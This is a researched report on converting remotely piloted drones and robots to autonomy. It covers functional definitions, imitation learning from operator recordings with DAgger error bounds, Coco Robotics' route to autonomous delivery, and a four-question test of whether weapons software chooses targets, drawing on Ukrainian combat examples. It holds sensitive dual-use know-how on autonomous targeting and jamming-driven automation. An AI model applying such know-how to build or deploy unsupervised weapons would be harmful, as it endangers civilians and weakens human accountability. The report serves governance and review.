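# Converting remotely piloted systems to autonomous operation: dual-use risks and governance

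## What changes when a remotely piloted system becomes autonomous

A remotely piloted system is a vehicle or robot with no one on board that a human operator controls over a communication link. Camera drones are a familiar example, and many bomb-disposal robots work the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, includes the operator in its definition of a remotely piloted aircraft. SKYbrary's *Key Risk Areas of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* reproduces the definition, in which a licensed remote pilot provides "real-time piloting control".

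Conversion is a change in software, hardware or permitted use that moves a task from the human operator to the machine. One reason owners want it is that a drone with nobody aboard to take over depends on its radio link. *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), names jamming and other countermeasures as one reason to develop navigation without an operator. Operators also cost money. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, count three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine. A firm that pays a pilot for every bridge it inspects has the same kind of expense on a smaller scale.

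### Piloted, supervised, autonomous

In remote piloting, the operator steers and reacts to what the sensors show. In supervised operation, software performs the task while a human watches and can approve, correct or stop it. In autonomous operation, the system performs the task without human intervention after activation.

"Supervised" can describe software that waits for approval before acting or software that acts unless the supervisor stops it. With the second kind, the action goes ahead if the supervisor looks away. The US Department of Defense counts weapons of the second kind as autonomous. Its January 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further operator input after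 activation. An older International Committee of the Red Cross paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, likewise treats supervision as a way of keeping some control over an autonomous system, through the ability to intervene and deactivate it.

People often confuse these terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026. A buyer who sees a system advertised as "supervised" should ask what it does if the supervisor doesn't intervene.

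### Autonomy belongs to functions

Few machines are entirely piloted or entirely autonomous. Navigation, detection, target selection and engagement (the application of force to a target) are separate functions, and engineers can automate any one of them while a person keeps control of the rest. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) treats autonomy for mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and system health separately. The idea comes from general engineering. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes a scale from 1, where a human makes all the decisions, to 10, where a computer does, and each task can have its own score.

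The functions divide further. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, lists among the engagement-related functions that the US military automated over the decades:

- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets
- cueing them to a human operator
- putting selected targets in order of priority
- timing when to fire
- terminal guidance, in which software steers the weapon through its final approach to a target.

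Weapons lawyers mostly define autonomy by function too. According to Sari (2026), most definitions are based on the capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. Autonomy can also be defined by the human's relationship to the machine or by the sophistication of the technology, as Hayir's *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* sets out. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses the functional approach. Under this approach, a landmine is an autonomous weapon system even though it contains no artificial intelligence, but a drone does not become one just because it navigates by itself and locks on to a target fixed beforehand.

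The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) add in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is no accepted benchmark for classing a given machine as a fully autonomous weapon.

### One inspection drone in four states

As a civil example of the functional view, suppose a company uses a drone to look for cracks and thinning metal in steel storage tanks, and automates the work in stages.

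| State | What the software does | What the human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully piloted | Steadies the drone and sends back video | Where to fly, what to photograph, whether a mark is a crack, what to do about it |
| Navigates by itself | Also plans the route and takes the photographs | Which tank to inspect and when, what the photographs show, what to do about it |
| Proposes findings | Also marks suspected cracks | Whether each marked crack is real, what to do about it |
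| Acts on findings | Also starts the response, such as taking the tank out of service | Whether to activate the system, within what limits, and when to stop it |

Self-navigation is readily achievable. The drones in *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising inspection fleets, divide the space around a structure into cells 2.5 metres across and search for a path through them. Each drone ranks the unfinished surfaces by distance, takes the closest one with the fewest other drones on it, and photographs every waypoint. The supervisor no longer chooses the route but still interprets the pictures. Because the route determines which pictures are taken, the supervisor also loses some control over what there is to interpret.

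Once software proposes findings, the human's job shrinks more than the table suggests. An inspector who reviews a list of suspected cracks can reject false alarms, but she will not see a crack the software missed unless she goes back through the raw photographs. The software's interpretation of an image can also affect where the drone goes next. In *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (2025), one software agent draws up a plan and a second repeatedly picks the best next step from a short list of actions, which includes moving, capturing an image, analysing an image and analysing gauges.

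The last state covers a wide range of actions, from taking a second measurement to shutting down equipment. There is already a decent case for autonomy in measurement. *Autonomous Aerial Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) compares manual and autonomous ultrasound inspection with a commercial quadrotor, which has to hold steady contact with the surface. A pilot can judge the contact force only from indirect cues, such as a change in propeller sound or in the aircraft's tilt, and has trouble correcting an unstable reading without a lot of practice. The autonomous inspections were highly repeatable, with centimetre-level accuracy measured against the drone's own estimate of its position. These results are a good reason to let software hold the probe, but they have no bearing on whether it should shut down equipment.

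Some designers deliberately stop short of full autonomy. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a control framework for teams of robots, the robots operate autonomously whenever they can, but a robot suspends its own mission and waits for a scientist to pick the precise measurement locations.

### Three routes to conversion

A software update is the least visible route to autonomy. The drone already has a camera, motors and a channel that accepts commands, so new code can issue the commands that a person used to send. The ultrasound experiment suggests how much existing equipment can do, since its software estimated contact force from propeller speeds and a model of the aircraft. The new software can also run at the control station, in which case the drone receives the same kind of commands as before and an inspector who examines it will find nothing new. Bondar and Mande make a related point about weapons,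 proposing that the US definition cover the software that directs a munition as well as the munition itself. The present definition still tends to focus attention on the flying hardware.

Someone can also make a remotely piloted system autonomous by adding a small computer that takes in the sensor feed and produces commands. The added hardware is a physical trace that helps inspectors, but if it comes from a third party, the original manufacturer may not know that its product has changed.

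The remaining route is to change the rules for using a capability that is already installed, with no technical change. The tank company might tell its inspectors that they no longer need to confirm each finding before the system acts. Many remotely piloted aircraft have a dormant capability of this kind in their lost-link behaviour, meaning what the aircraft does when it loses contact with its operator. The aviation guidance that SKYbrary cites calls for a backup mode in which the aircraft reverts to autonomous flight to protect other airspace users. An operator who began using that mode for routine trips would have made the flight function autonomous by changing only the operating rules.

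Conversions will often combine the routes. A company might install the software in spring, run it for months with a human approving every action, and drop the approval step in autumn. On the functional view, the task moves to the software in autumn, though the engineers would probably date the conversion to spring.

### How conversion differs from building for autonomy

Some systems are designed to be autonomous from the start. Mines are a crude example, and warehouse robots and air-defence systems can be designed this way too. The designers choose sensors to suit the software, the testers run the machine without an operator, and the reviewers see the version that people will use.

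A converted system comes with approvals, manuals and training meant for a system with a person at the controls. Its camera may suit a human eye better than a detection program. Unlike a new design, it also comes with recordings of what operators saw and did, which can train the software that replaces them. The distinction between converted systems and new autonomous designs is less clear when a manufacturer sells a piloted product with autonomy already planned for a later release. For those governing the change, which version the reviewer examined matters more than what the engineers intended.

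### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export control, "dual-use" describes an item with both civil and military applications, and drones easily qualify. A UNIDIR primer lists logistics, search and rescue, communication relay and surveillance as shared functions, and only target acquisition and strike as exclusively military. The primer adds that export thresholds are hard to keep up to date with civil systems, and suggests sorting drones by capability. Hepworth and colleagues observe that searching farmland for weeds is similar enough to military surveillance that the knowledge transfers with little modification. They also warn that other transfers are much harder, because military users contend with poor bandwidth, delays and intermittent signals. A good record in civil work is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform in a war.

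Here, "dual-use" also describes a single platform that people can run either under supervision or autonomously. *MOSAIC* is dual-use in this sense because an operator can take direct control of any robot in the team or leave it to work alone.

Whether a drone is civil or military is independent of whether it is supervised or autonomous. A crop-spraying drone can become autonomous and remain entirely civil, and so can a military drone that never had a civil use become autonomous. Rules written for civil and military use can therefore fail to cover a change from supervised to autonomous use. *Armed and dangerous*, Grand-Clément's summary of United Nations webinars on drones, notes that classifications based on technical characteristics become obsolete as technology and use evolve. A drone classified by weight, range or altitude would stay in the same category if its software began to select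 targets.

### The risks, in order

The first risk is that only the piloted version was reviewed. A reviewer who approved a drone with an operator was relying on that operator's judgement, perhaps without saying so in writing. For weapons, the ICRC holds that states must carry out a new legal review (an assessment of whether using the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances) when a modification changes the weapon's function or effects, but someone has to notice that it has. A US memorandum of 28 September 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars the armed services from repeating a system's safety review for an unchanged use unless a material change has introduced a new risk. The memorandum applies only to counter-drone equipment and its aim is reasonable, but under a rule like that, whether a system is reviewed again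 after a software update depends on who decides if the update is material.

Piloted flying can leave parts of a drone's autopilot software untested. In a civil aviation example from February 2016, operators lost control of a 50-kilogram drone during a test in northern Belgium. A faulty cable had interrupted the link, and a previously unidentified design flaw in the autopilot software then stopped the default recovery process from working. The drone climbed to 4,000 feet and flew into France, where it crash-landed after its engine stopped, according to SKYbrary.

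Another risk is that nobody tells the buyer or regulator that a system has become autonomous. This risk is inferred more from how disclosure works than from documented cases. Grand-Clément finds transparency in drone transfers insufficient and notes that states may choose whether to report national production and transfers. Those reporting schemes cover deliveries, and an update to a drone delivered three years ago does not clearly count as one. UNIDIR points out that the owner may lack information too, since an operator who relies on open-source technology may know little about who is behind it.

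Conversion could also spread autonomy to users who could not have built it themselves. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), from a campaign that seeks a ban, reported that nearly every country with a substantial weapons industry was already adding autonomous functions to its products. Conversion could take the capability well beyond these producers, because training and testing the software requires data and skilled engineers, but copying the finished program requires neither. Armed groups can already assemble capable drones from commercial components, many of which fall outside export controls. A copied program may well perform badly on a different airframe with a different camera, which would make it less useful and more dangerous to bystanders.

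Finally, responsibility for harm becomes less clear. An investigator can usually trace what a piloted drone did to a command and the person who gave it. After conversion, those who might be responsible include the person who activated the system, the supervisor who did not stop it, the company that wrote the update and the manager who dropped the approval step. The ICRC says that the humans who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must remain accountable for judging its lawfulness, but it expressly excludes from its paper the difficulty of holding users of autonomous weapons to account. Civil operators face a similar problem. Under aviation guidance, the remote pilot is responsible for avoiding collisions, but automation is also expected to take over that task when the link fails. If the aircraft then hits something, the pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision that she had no means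 of preventing.

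## How records of human operators train autonomous control

A remote operator's camera feed and commands pass through a computer, so the company running the system can save them. After a year of ordinary work, the company has many examples of what a competent operator saw and then did. In imitation learning, engineers use such examples to train a control program to reproduce the operators' actions.

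Remotely piloted systems suit this method unusually well. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that a human demonstrator often has more sensory input than the robot learning from her, so the robot may be unable to copy her exactly. A driver inside a car, for example, can hear a siren and look over her shoulder. This gap is smaller for a remote operator because she sees mostly what the robot's cameras see, although she may also have a map on a second screen or a customer on the phone.

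### From the first recording to an unsupervised robot

Suppose a company has 200 delivery robots on city pavements, each with a remote driver. (The company is invented.) Its route to autonomy could have eight stages:

1. The company saves the video, sensor readings, operator commands and outcome of each trip, with a common clock. The clock matters because video takes time to arrive. If the operator saw each frame half a second late, her command belongs with the earlier frame.
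2. Engineers select what to train on. Most pavement driving is uneventful, so they keep a sample of it and search for crossings, crowds and near misses. They may also drop trips by careless operators.
3. Annotators label part of the material, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian in a video frame.
4. Engineers train the models, adjusting their internal numbers until the outputs match the labels or the operators' commands as closely as possible.
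5. They test the models on held-out records, which are trips that they kept out of the training set. If frames from one trip end up in both sets, the test partly measures memory.
6. The software runs silently beside the operator. It receives the live feed and computes commands, but only the operator's commands reach the wheels. Engineers compare the two.
7. In supervised release, the software drives while an operator watches and can take over.
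8. Engineers add the takeovers to the training set, retrain the models and send the new version to the fleet.

The last two stages repeat until the company decides that it can do without the supervisor. If the robot keeps going when the operator looks away, the software is already doing the driving by stage 7. To a bystander on the street, stage 6 looks like ordinary remote piloting, even though the company now has software that might replace the operator.

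### Perception and control need different records

A perception model identifies and locates objects in an image. Engineers need annotated images to train one, and the annotators must be paid.

A control policy is a program that turns observations into commands. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes as learning from pairs of observations and demonstrated actions. Here, the demonstrated actions are the commands that operators gave. These commands serve as the labels, so the company gets its labels from work it was already paying for.

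Some developers train a single model that converts camera images directly into commands. This saves annotation but removes the separate perception output that a reviewer could use to check, for example, whether the robot detected a child. Without that output, she may see only that the robot turned left.

| Record | What a model can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | What streets look like and how scenes usually develop | The operator's commands, and what other commands would have led to |
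| Annotated images | How to find the kinds of object that annotators labelled | What to do about them, and any kind of object nobody labelled |
| Video with operator commands | What operators did in the situations they met | How to escape situations that good operators avoid |
| Intervention data (records of humans correcting or taking over from the software) | How to recover from the software's own mistakes | Mistakes that the supervisor did not notice |
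| Trip outcomes | Which trips succeeded | Which decision caused a failure |

Even the paired records leave out the operator's reasons. If a crowd usually stands at a red light, a robot that copies the operator's stops may have learned to stop for crowds rather than for the light. Zhou (2025), chief AI scientist at the Californian delivery-robot company Coco Robotics, similarly writes in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* that pretraining on video does not directly teach causal understanding or decision-making in unseen scenarios.

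### How copying errors accumulate

The classical analysis of imitation learning concerns a program that takes T decisions in a row. At each decision it has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the operator, measured in the situations that the operator herself got into. A bad step costs at most 1. Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound, which they credit to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell:

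J(software) ≤ J(operator) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The probability of at least one mistake in a run is at most about Tε. The other factor comes from the mistakes that may follow the first. The robot could end up half off the kerb, where no operator ever took it, so its training data has no examples of what to do there. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which could be as many as T steps.

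A robot that issues five commands a second reaches T = 1,000 in a little over three minutes. If ε = 0.0001, about one run in ten of that length contains a mistake. That mistake can add up to 1,000 to the cost, so the bound on the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Doubling the length of the run would quadruple the bound. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which the cost does grow with the square of T, so a better proof could not remove the quadratic term for plain copying in general.

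The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a program on the operator's recordings. They then let it drive, ask the operator what she would have done in the situations it reached, add her answers to the data, and retrain on everything. After several rounds the training set covers the places where the software's own errors take it. If ε is now the error rate in those places, the bound becomes:

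J(software) ≤ J(operator) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator drives from then on. It is small for a robot that drifts towards a hedge. With u = 1, the same numbers give a bound of 0.1, and with u = 5 they give 0.5. But if a mistake is irreversible, such as rolling into a canal, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

The contrast between 100 and 0.1 depends on several assumptions. The two formulas measure ε in different situations, and the software may well have a higher error rate in the difficult situations it reaches under its own control. DAgger's full guarantee also requires more training rounds as uT grows, and it adds a constant that does not depend on T but could easily exceed 0.1 here. Both figures are worst-case bounds, so they are no reason to expect a thousandfold improvement in a real robot. In the original experiments,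 DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where it learned from a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where it learned from a planning program.

Auditors should check which situations a company used to measure ε. Held-out trips and silent running both measure it in situations the operator created, because her commands move the robot. Software that agrees with her 99.99% of the time in silent running has an ε of 0.0001, but engineers can find out only when it drives whether its slips are rare and harmless or whether its runs might go badly wrong after the first slip.

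### Later results on the quadratic gap

Theorists have since argued about how much corrections add. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that part of the problem lay in how engineers scored the copying. It uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual action. The worst-case shortfall then grows only in proportion to T, even without corrections. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one of the candidate programs matches the expert exactly, and that the same program runs at every step. Under these conditions, corrections offer no further improvement in general. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

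Robots often violate these conditions. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned program will almost never match the operator exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If both the expert and the learned program behave smoothly and predictably, this can happen even when the machine is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. In an unstable system, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes the assumptions behind the more optimistic theory as ill-suited to continuous control.

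Some partial fixes need no corrections. In action chunking, for example, the program commits to several commands at once. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual rationale that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. However, the robot reacts more slowly to anything that happens during a chunk. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that more complex programs can help, and that plain copying works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. A company could therefore ask its operators to drive less precisely now and then to widen that range, although this might endanger pedestrians.

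Whether corrections beat copying also depends on how the expert's work is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole recorded runs, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each situation the expert has to label. Li and Zhang prove that corrections can beat copying when mistakes are easy to recover from and a correction does not take much more effort than an ordinary label. On several simulated control tasks, their interactive method matched or surpassed copying with half as many labels.

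The pessimistic results seem closer to practice than the optimistic ones for a remotely piloted robot, because steering and speed are continuous and human operators are inconsistent. The T² law oversimplifies how fast errors grow, but the case for collecting corrections still holds.

### Supervised operation is a form of training

Each of the invented company's 200 robots travels 20 km a day for 300 days, for a fleet total of 1.2 million km a year. In supervised operation, an operator intervenes once every 5 km, so the company collects 240,000 corrections a year, or 800 per working day. Suppose retraining then reduces the rate to one intervention every 50 km, or 24,000 a year. If each intervention takes two minutes, the operators' hands-on work drops from 8,000 hours a year to 800, and each operator can supervise many more robots.

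An operator's correction is valuable for training because it identifies a situation the software handled badly and supplies a better action, whereas an uneventful kilometre mostly repeats what the software already does well. Corrections become scarcer as the software improves, and the remaining ones tend to come from harder cases.

A falling intervention rate can overstate progress, because the rate also falls if the company moves to easier streets, tells operators to wait longer before stepping in, or gives each operator so many robots that they miss problems. The figure is stronger evidence if the routes, instructions and staffing stayed the same.

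How the company collects corrections affects what the software learns. *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, describes two arrangements. In one, the operator decides when to take control. In the other, the robot signals for help when it assesses a situation as unfamiliar or risky, within a limit on the amount of supervision. The paper also cites earlier work in which operators first brought the robot back to a familiar state and then completed the task, which taught the robot to try again after a failure.

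Neither arrangement quite matches the theory. DAgger requires a record of what the operator would do throughout the software's run, but a supervisor usually says what she would do only when something alarms her. If engineers treat the rest of the run as correct, as they may be tempted to, they train the software to copy every mistake she overlooked.

A regulator or customer may require a human supervisor only for safety. Unless the terms restrict recording, the supervision also produces the data that makes the supervisor unnecessary. Safety and data collection can also conflict. Safety requires the operator to take over early, but an early takeover prevents anyone from learning whether the software would have recovered by itself. A company that wants informative data therefore has some reason to let the robot get further into trouble before the operator takes over.

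### A company that followed this route

Coco Robotics, founded in January 2020, initially relied on remote drivers rather than an autonomous system, according to Global Venturing's *Coco catches $36m series A*. In *Autonomy at Coco*, the company says its strategy from the start was to build a business that produced revenue and data, then train models on the data. It says its robots, then numbering in the hundreds, produced tens of thousands of hours of data a month "without extra effort or dedicated teams".

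By October 2025, operators were monitoring the robots and intervening in uncertain situations. Zhou described each intervention as a potential training signal and said Coco was developing ways for its models to learn directly from them. In February 2026, the company launched Coco 2, which it told Semafor would operate fully autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers (Jones, 2026, *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). In its launch announcement, Coco Robotics (2026) attributed part of the improvement to "human-in-the-loop learnings".

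People still have a role. Coco Robotics (2026) said in July that every ten robots require about one full-time operations job, with duties including monitoring, maintenance and charging. "Fully autonomous" is the company's own description, and the mileage and delivery totals it advertises do not show how often a person intervenes. The intervention rate would be far more useful to a buyer who wants to know how much of the driving is now automated.

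The invented fleet, which covers about 750,000 miles a year, is realistic in scale. In the partner article *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*, Musa (2026) reports that Coco has built more than 1,000 robots and that its fleet has travelled more than one million miles, although Coco had already claimed "millions" in its February announcement. A company of this size can also supply data to others. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), a research paper on pavement robots, thanks Coco for donating data and equipment.

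### Robots that learn from their own successes

Human operators do not have to keep correcting robots indefinitely. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes experiments with up to 96 robots on five manipulation tasks, including packing phones. The researchers first trained a shared policy on human demonstrations and then on human interventions. After that, the operators no longer demonstrated or intervened. They only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace, while the software learned from the robots' own successful runs.

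The method also uses failures. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches all the robots' successful runs for similar passages. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did in those passages. With 96 robots, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. When tested on two robots that had contributed no training data, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials across the five tasks.

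These strong results suggest that an operator's recorded commands may be needed only to get a policy started. The final policies failed between one and eight times in each task's 120 trials. A failed attempt at packing a phone does little harm because someone resets the table, but pavement robots cannot learn as freely from collisions with pedestrians. The experiment also still needed people, because every update depended on a human judgement of whether the attempt had succeeded.

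### Is operational data enough?

"Every mile our robots have driven has made the whole fleet smarter," Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, said at the February launch. There is good evidence that recorded demonstrations are a powerful source of training data. *Physical AI* cites a comparison of six training methods on simulated and real tasks. Recorded human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods tested, which train a program by trial and error with a score, could not. But driving more miles of the same kind does little to close several of the gaps.

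Records of human operators contain few examples of rare events. If a dangerous situation occurs once per million kilometres, a hypothetical fleet that drives 1.2 million kilometres a year would record it 1.2 times a year on average, with roughly a 30% chance of recording no examples in a given year. With only one or two examples, engineers have little data for training and almost none for testing.

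Operators also make mistakes, and software trained to match them will learn some of those mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study a learner that has to match an error-free version of an expert who sometimes errs at random. If the learner has only recordings, the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with their length. By the growth factor in their result, for runs of 1,000 steps, an expert who errs once in 1,000 steps multiplies the number needed by a little under three, and one who errs once in 100 steps multiplies it by more than 20,000. The number grows far more slowly if the learner can instead ask the expert about situations it reached itself. The paper is motivated by language models and its experiments use them and arithmetic, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to robots.

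Random slips are easier to deal with than habits that all the operators share. If they all habitually cross on a late signal, their corrections will contain the same habit, and a program that copies it will score well on every test that treats the operators as the standard. Outcome records may not reveal the habit either, because it is usually harmless.

A new city, heavy snow or a replacement camera can also put the robot in conditions its records don't cover. Coco's robots spend about a week mapping a new city before launch, according to Jones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies policies trained on old recordings and then used in surroundings that may respond in arbitrarily different ways. It lets the policy abstain partway through a run. For a delivery robot, this could mean stopping and calling an operator, so the company would still need to employ some. In war, some of the changes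 are deliberate. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target-recognition models need continuous real-world updates as adversaries adapt their methods of evasion.

Records often lack failures because good operators avoid them, supervisors step in before they happen, and engineers may delete failed runs. Deletion stops a policy that imitates all its training data from copying the failures, but it also removes the kind of data that *Learning from Fleet Experience* used to decide where its robots needed more practice. Companies would do better to keep failed runs and label them clearly.

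Simulation can fill some of these gaps. Coco trains its models by reinforcement learning in simulated streets, where a pedestrian can step out unexpectedly thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. But a simulator contains only the hazards its builders included or reconstructed from recordings. Zhou says Coco builds some of its simulated scenes from the robots' own video, so its simulations partly reuse operational data.

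Developers can also use public data. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot* cites CityWalker, a project that used web-scale videos to train models for urban navigation. But ordinary public video doesn't include an operator's commands, so developers have to infer the actions from how the camera moved. It is also filmed with different cameras and from different heights than the robot's, often by someone holding the camera while walking.

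A competitor without a fleet could therefore make some progress using simulation and public video, and rules that cover only operational data would not stop it. But neither source would give it a record of where its own software fails on its own robots in real streets. To get that record, it would have to run the robots on pavements with people supervising them.

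## Judging how far a weapon has moved from operator to machine

The operator of an armed drone decides what to attack, a decision the driver of a delivery robot never has to make. Giving software that decision matters more than giving it the steering, but the usual labels seldom show whether this has happened. Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy, according to CSIS, and people there often call a platform autonomous simply because it has no crew or can navigate. The label "AI-guided" is just as vague. A reviewer will learn more by working out how a single attack would happen than by relying on the label.

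### Four questions about one attack

1. **Who chose the specific target?** A specific target is this truck at this crossroads. "Trucks" is a category and "the north side of the village" is an area. If people settled only the category and the area, the software chose the target.
2. **When?** The longer the gap between the choice and the impact, the more the scene can change.
3. **On what information?** The person may have watched live video, or may have seen only a label that the software produced.
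4. **Could anyone still have stopped the attack?** That takes a working link, a person watching, a command that cancels the attack and enough time to send it.

The first answer determines whether the weapon is autonomous under the US and Red Cross definitions, even if a supervisor can cancel the attack. The other answers show how meaningful the human's choice is.

Many weapons have several modes, and the reviewer should answer the questions for each one, including the mode a weapon enters when it loses its radio link. If a drone needs an operator's approval to attack while the link works but attacks without approval when the link fails, it is an autonomous weapon wherever the enemy jams the link. The answers also go out of date when the software changes, which can happen quickly. A US Air Force prototype, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs mid-flight, according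 to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

| Arrangement | Who chose the specific target? | When? | On what information? | Who could still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot | Up to the last moment | Live video | The pilot, while the link works |
| Terminal guidance | The operator | Before handing over to the software | Live video up to the handover | The operator, if the link survives and the software accepts a cancellation |
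| Software proposes, a person approves | The person, from the software's suggestions | At approval, which may be long before the strike | The software's output and whatever else the person checks | The person until approval, then whoever controls the weapon |
| Drone searches an area for a trained category | The software | After arrival | The drone's camera and its training | Nobody, if there is no link |

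VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a case of terminal guidance near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous quadcopter, while his navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target, the east face of a warehouse. The pilot locked on and flipped a switch that gave control to the software. The drone lost contact with both men near the ground but still hit the outer wall. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt.

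Two people chose that wall shortly before the impact, using live video, a map and a reconnaissance report. After the link failed, neither of them could have stopped the attack. The Bumblebee was therefore no better than a fully autonomous weapon on the fourth question, and only the answer to the first question distinguishes it from one.

Longer lock-on ranges weaken the second answer. CSIS reports that recognition range grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, a drone takes 15 seconds to cover 300 metres and 100 seconds to cover 2 km. Someone on foot can walk about 20 metres in 15 seconds and 140 metres in 100 seconds, so a street that was empty at lock-on may have people in it at impact.

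The first answer can also change in flight. Suppose an operator locks on to a military truck, the truck passes behind a barn, and the software locks on to a civilian truck coming out on the other side. The drone is now attacking a target chosen by the software rather than the operator. A buyer of terminal guidance should ask what the module does after it loses a lock.

For software that proposes targets, the third question matters most. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for human approval. Hindustan Times, which summarises those reports, adds that the Israel Defense Forces reject this description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. However Lavender works, an approver who sees only the software's output has no independent basis for rejecting a target, so a reviewer should give little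 weight to her formal approval.

A drone that flies to a building's coordinates without a pilot or communications link is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target, even if they did so hours earlier from an old photograph.

### Why the war in Ukraine pushes systems this way

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A piloted drone needs its radio link until impact, one with terminal guidance needs it only until the operator locks on, and one that searches for targets on its own doesn't need it. If the jamming begins farther out than the guidance module can lock on, the army has to extend the lock-on range or give up the operator's choice of target.

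Software that asks an operator for approval is attractive because it saves people's time, not because it resists jamming, which can block the request as easily as it blocks steering commands. CSIS describes software that analyses drone footage and identifies equipment, which eases the load on tired soldiers of uneven skill.

An army can respond to jamming in ways that keep a human pilot instead of automating the drone. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. It later turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

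Drone pilots are scarce and in danger. Russia has far more soldiers, and CSIS calls removing people from direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's forces. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone with no control link emits no signal that could reveal its operator's location. Autonomous functions also allow more people to do the job, since a soldier can learn to use such a drone in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS.

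The computers are cheap as well. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that adds target lock and a camera to other makers' drones. The company says the module costs from $150, adds 10% to 20% to a drone's price and multiplies hit rates by two to five. Even if it only doubled the hit rate, the cost per hit would fall by 40% to 45%.

An army that has bought drones with terminal guidance may need only different software to make them find their own targets. With the hardware in place, the remaining obstacles are the difficulty of making the software good enough and any rule against using it.

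### How far the change had gone by late 2026

CSIS based its findings on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and they cover events up to December 2024. Its main finding is that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. These numbers are consistent, since a drone that succeeds 10–20% of the time needs five to ten attempts on average, but they are estimates from people who were buying or selling the technology. A controlled comparison would be more convincing.

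AI-enhanced drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that humans still made the engagement decisions. Even the December 2024 assault near Lyptsi, which used dozens of ground vehicles and drones but no infantry, relied on remote operators.

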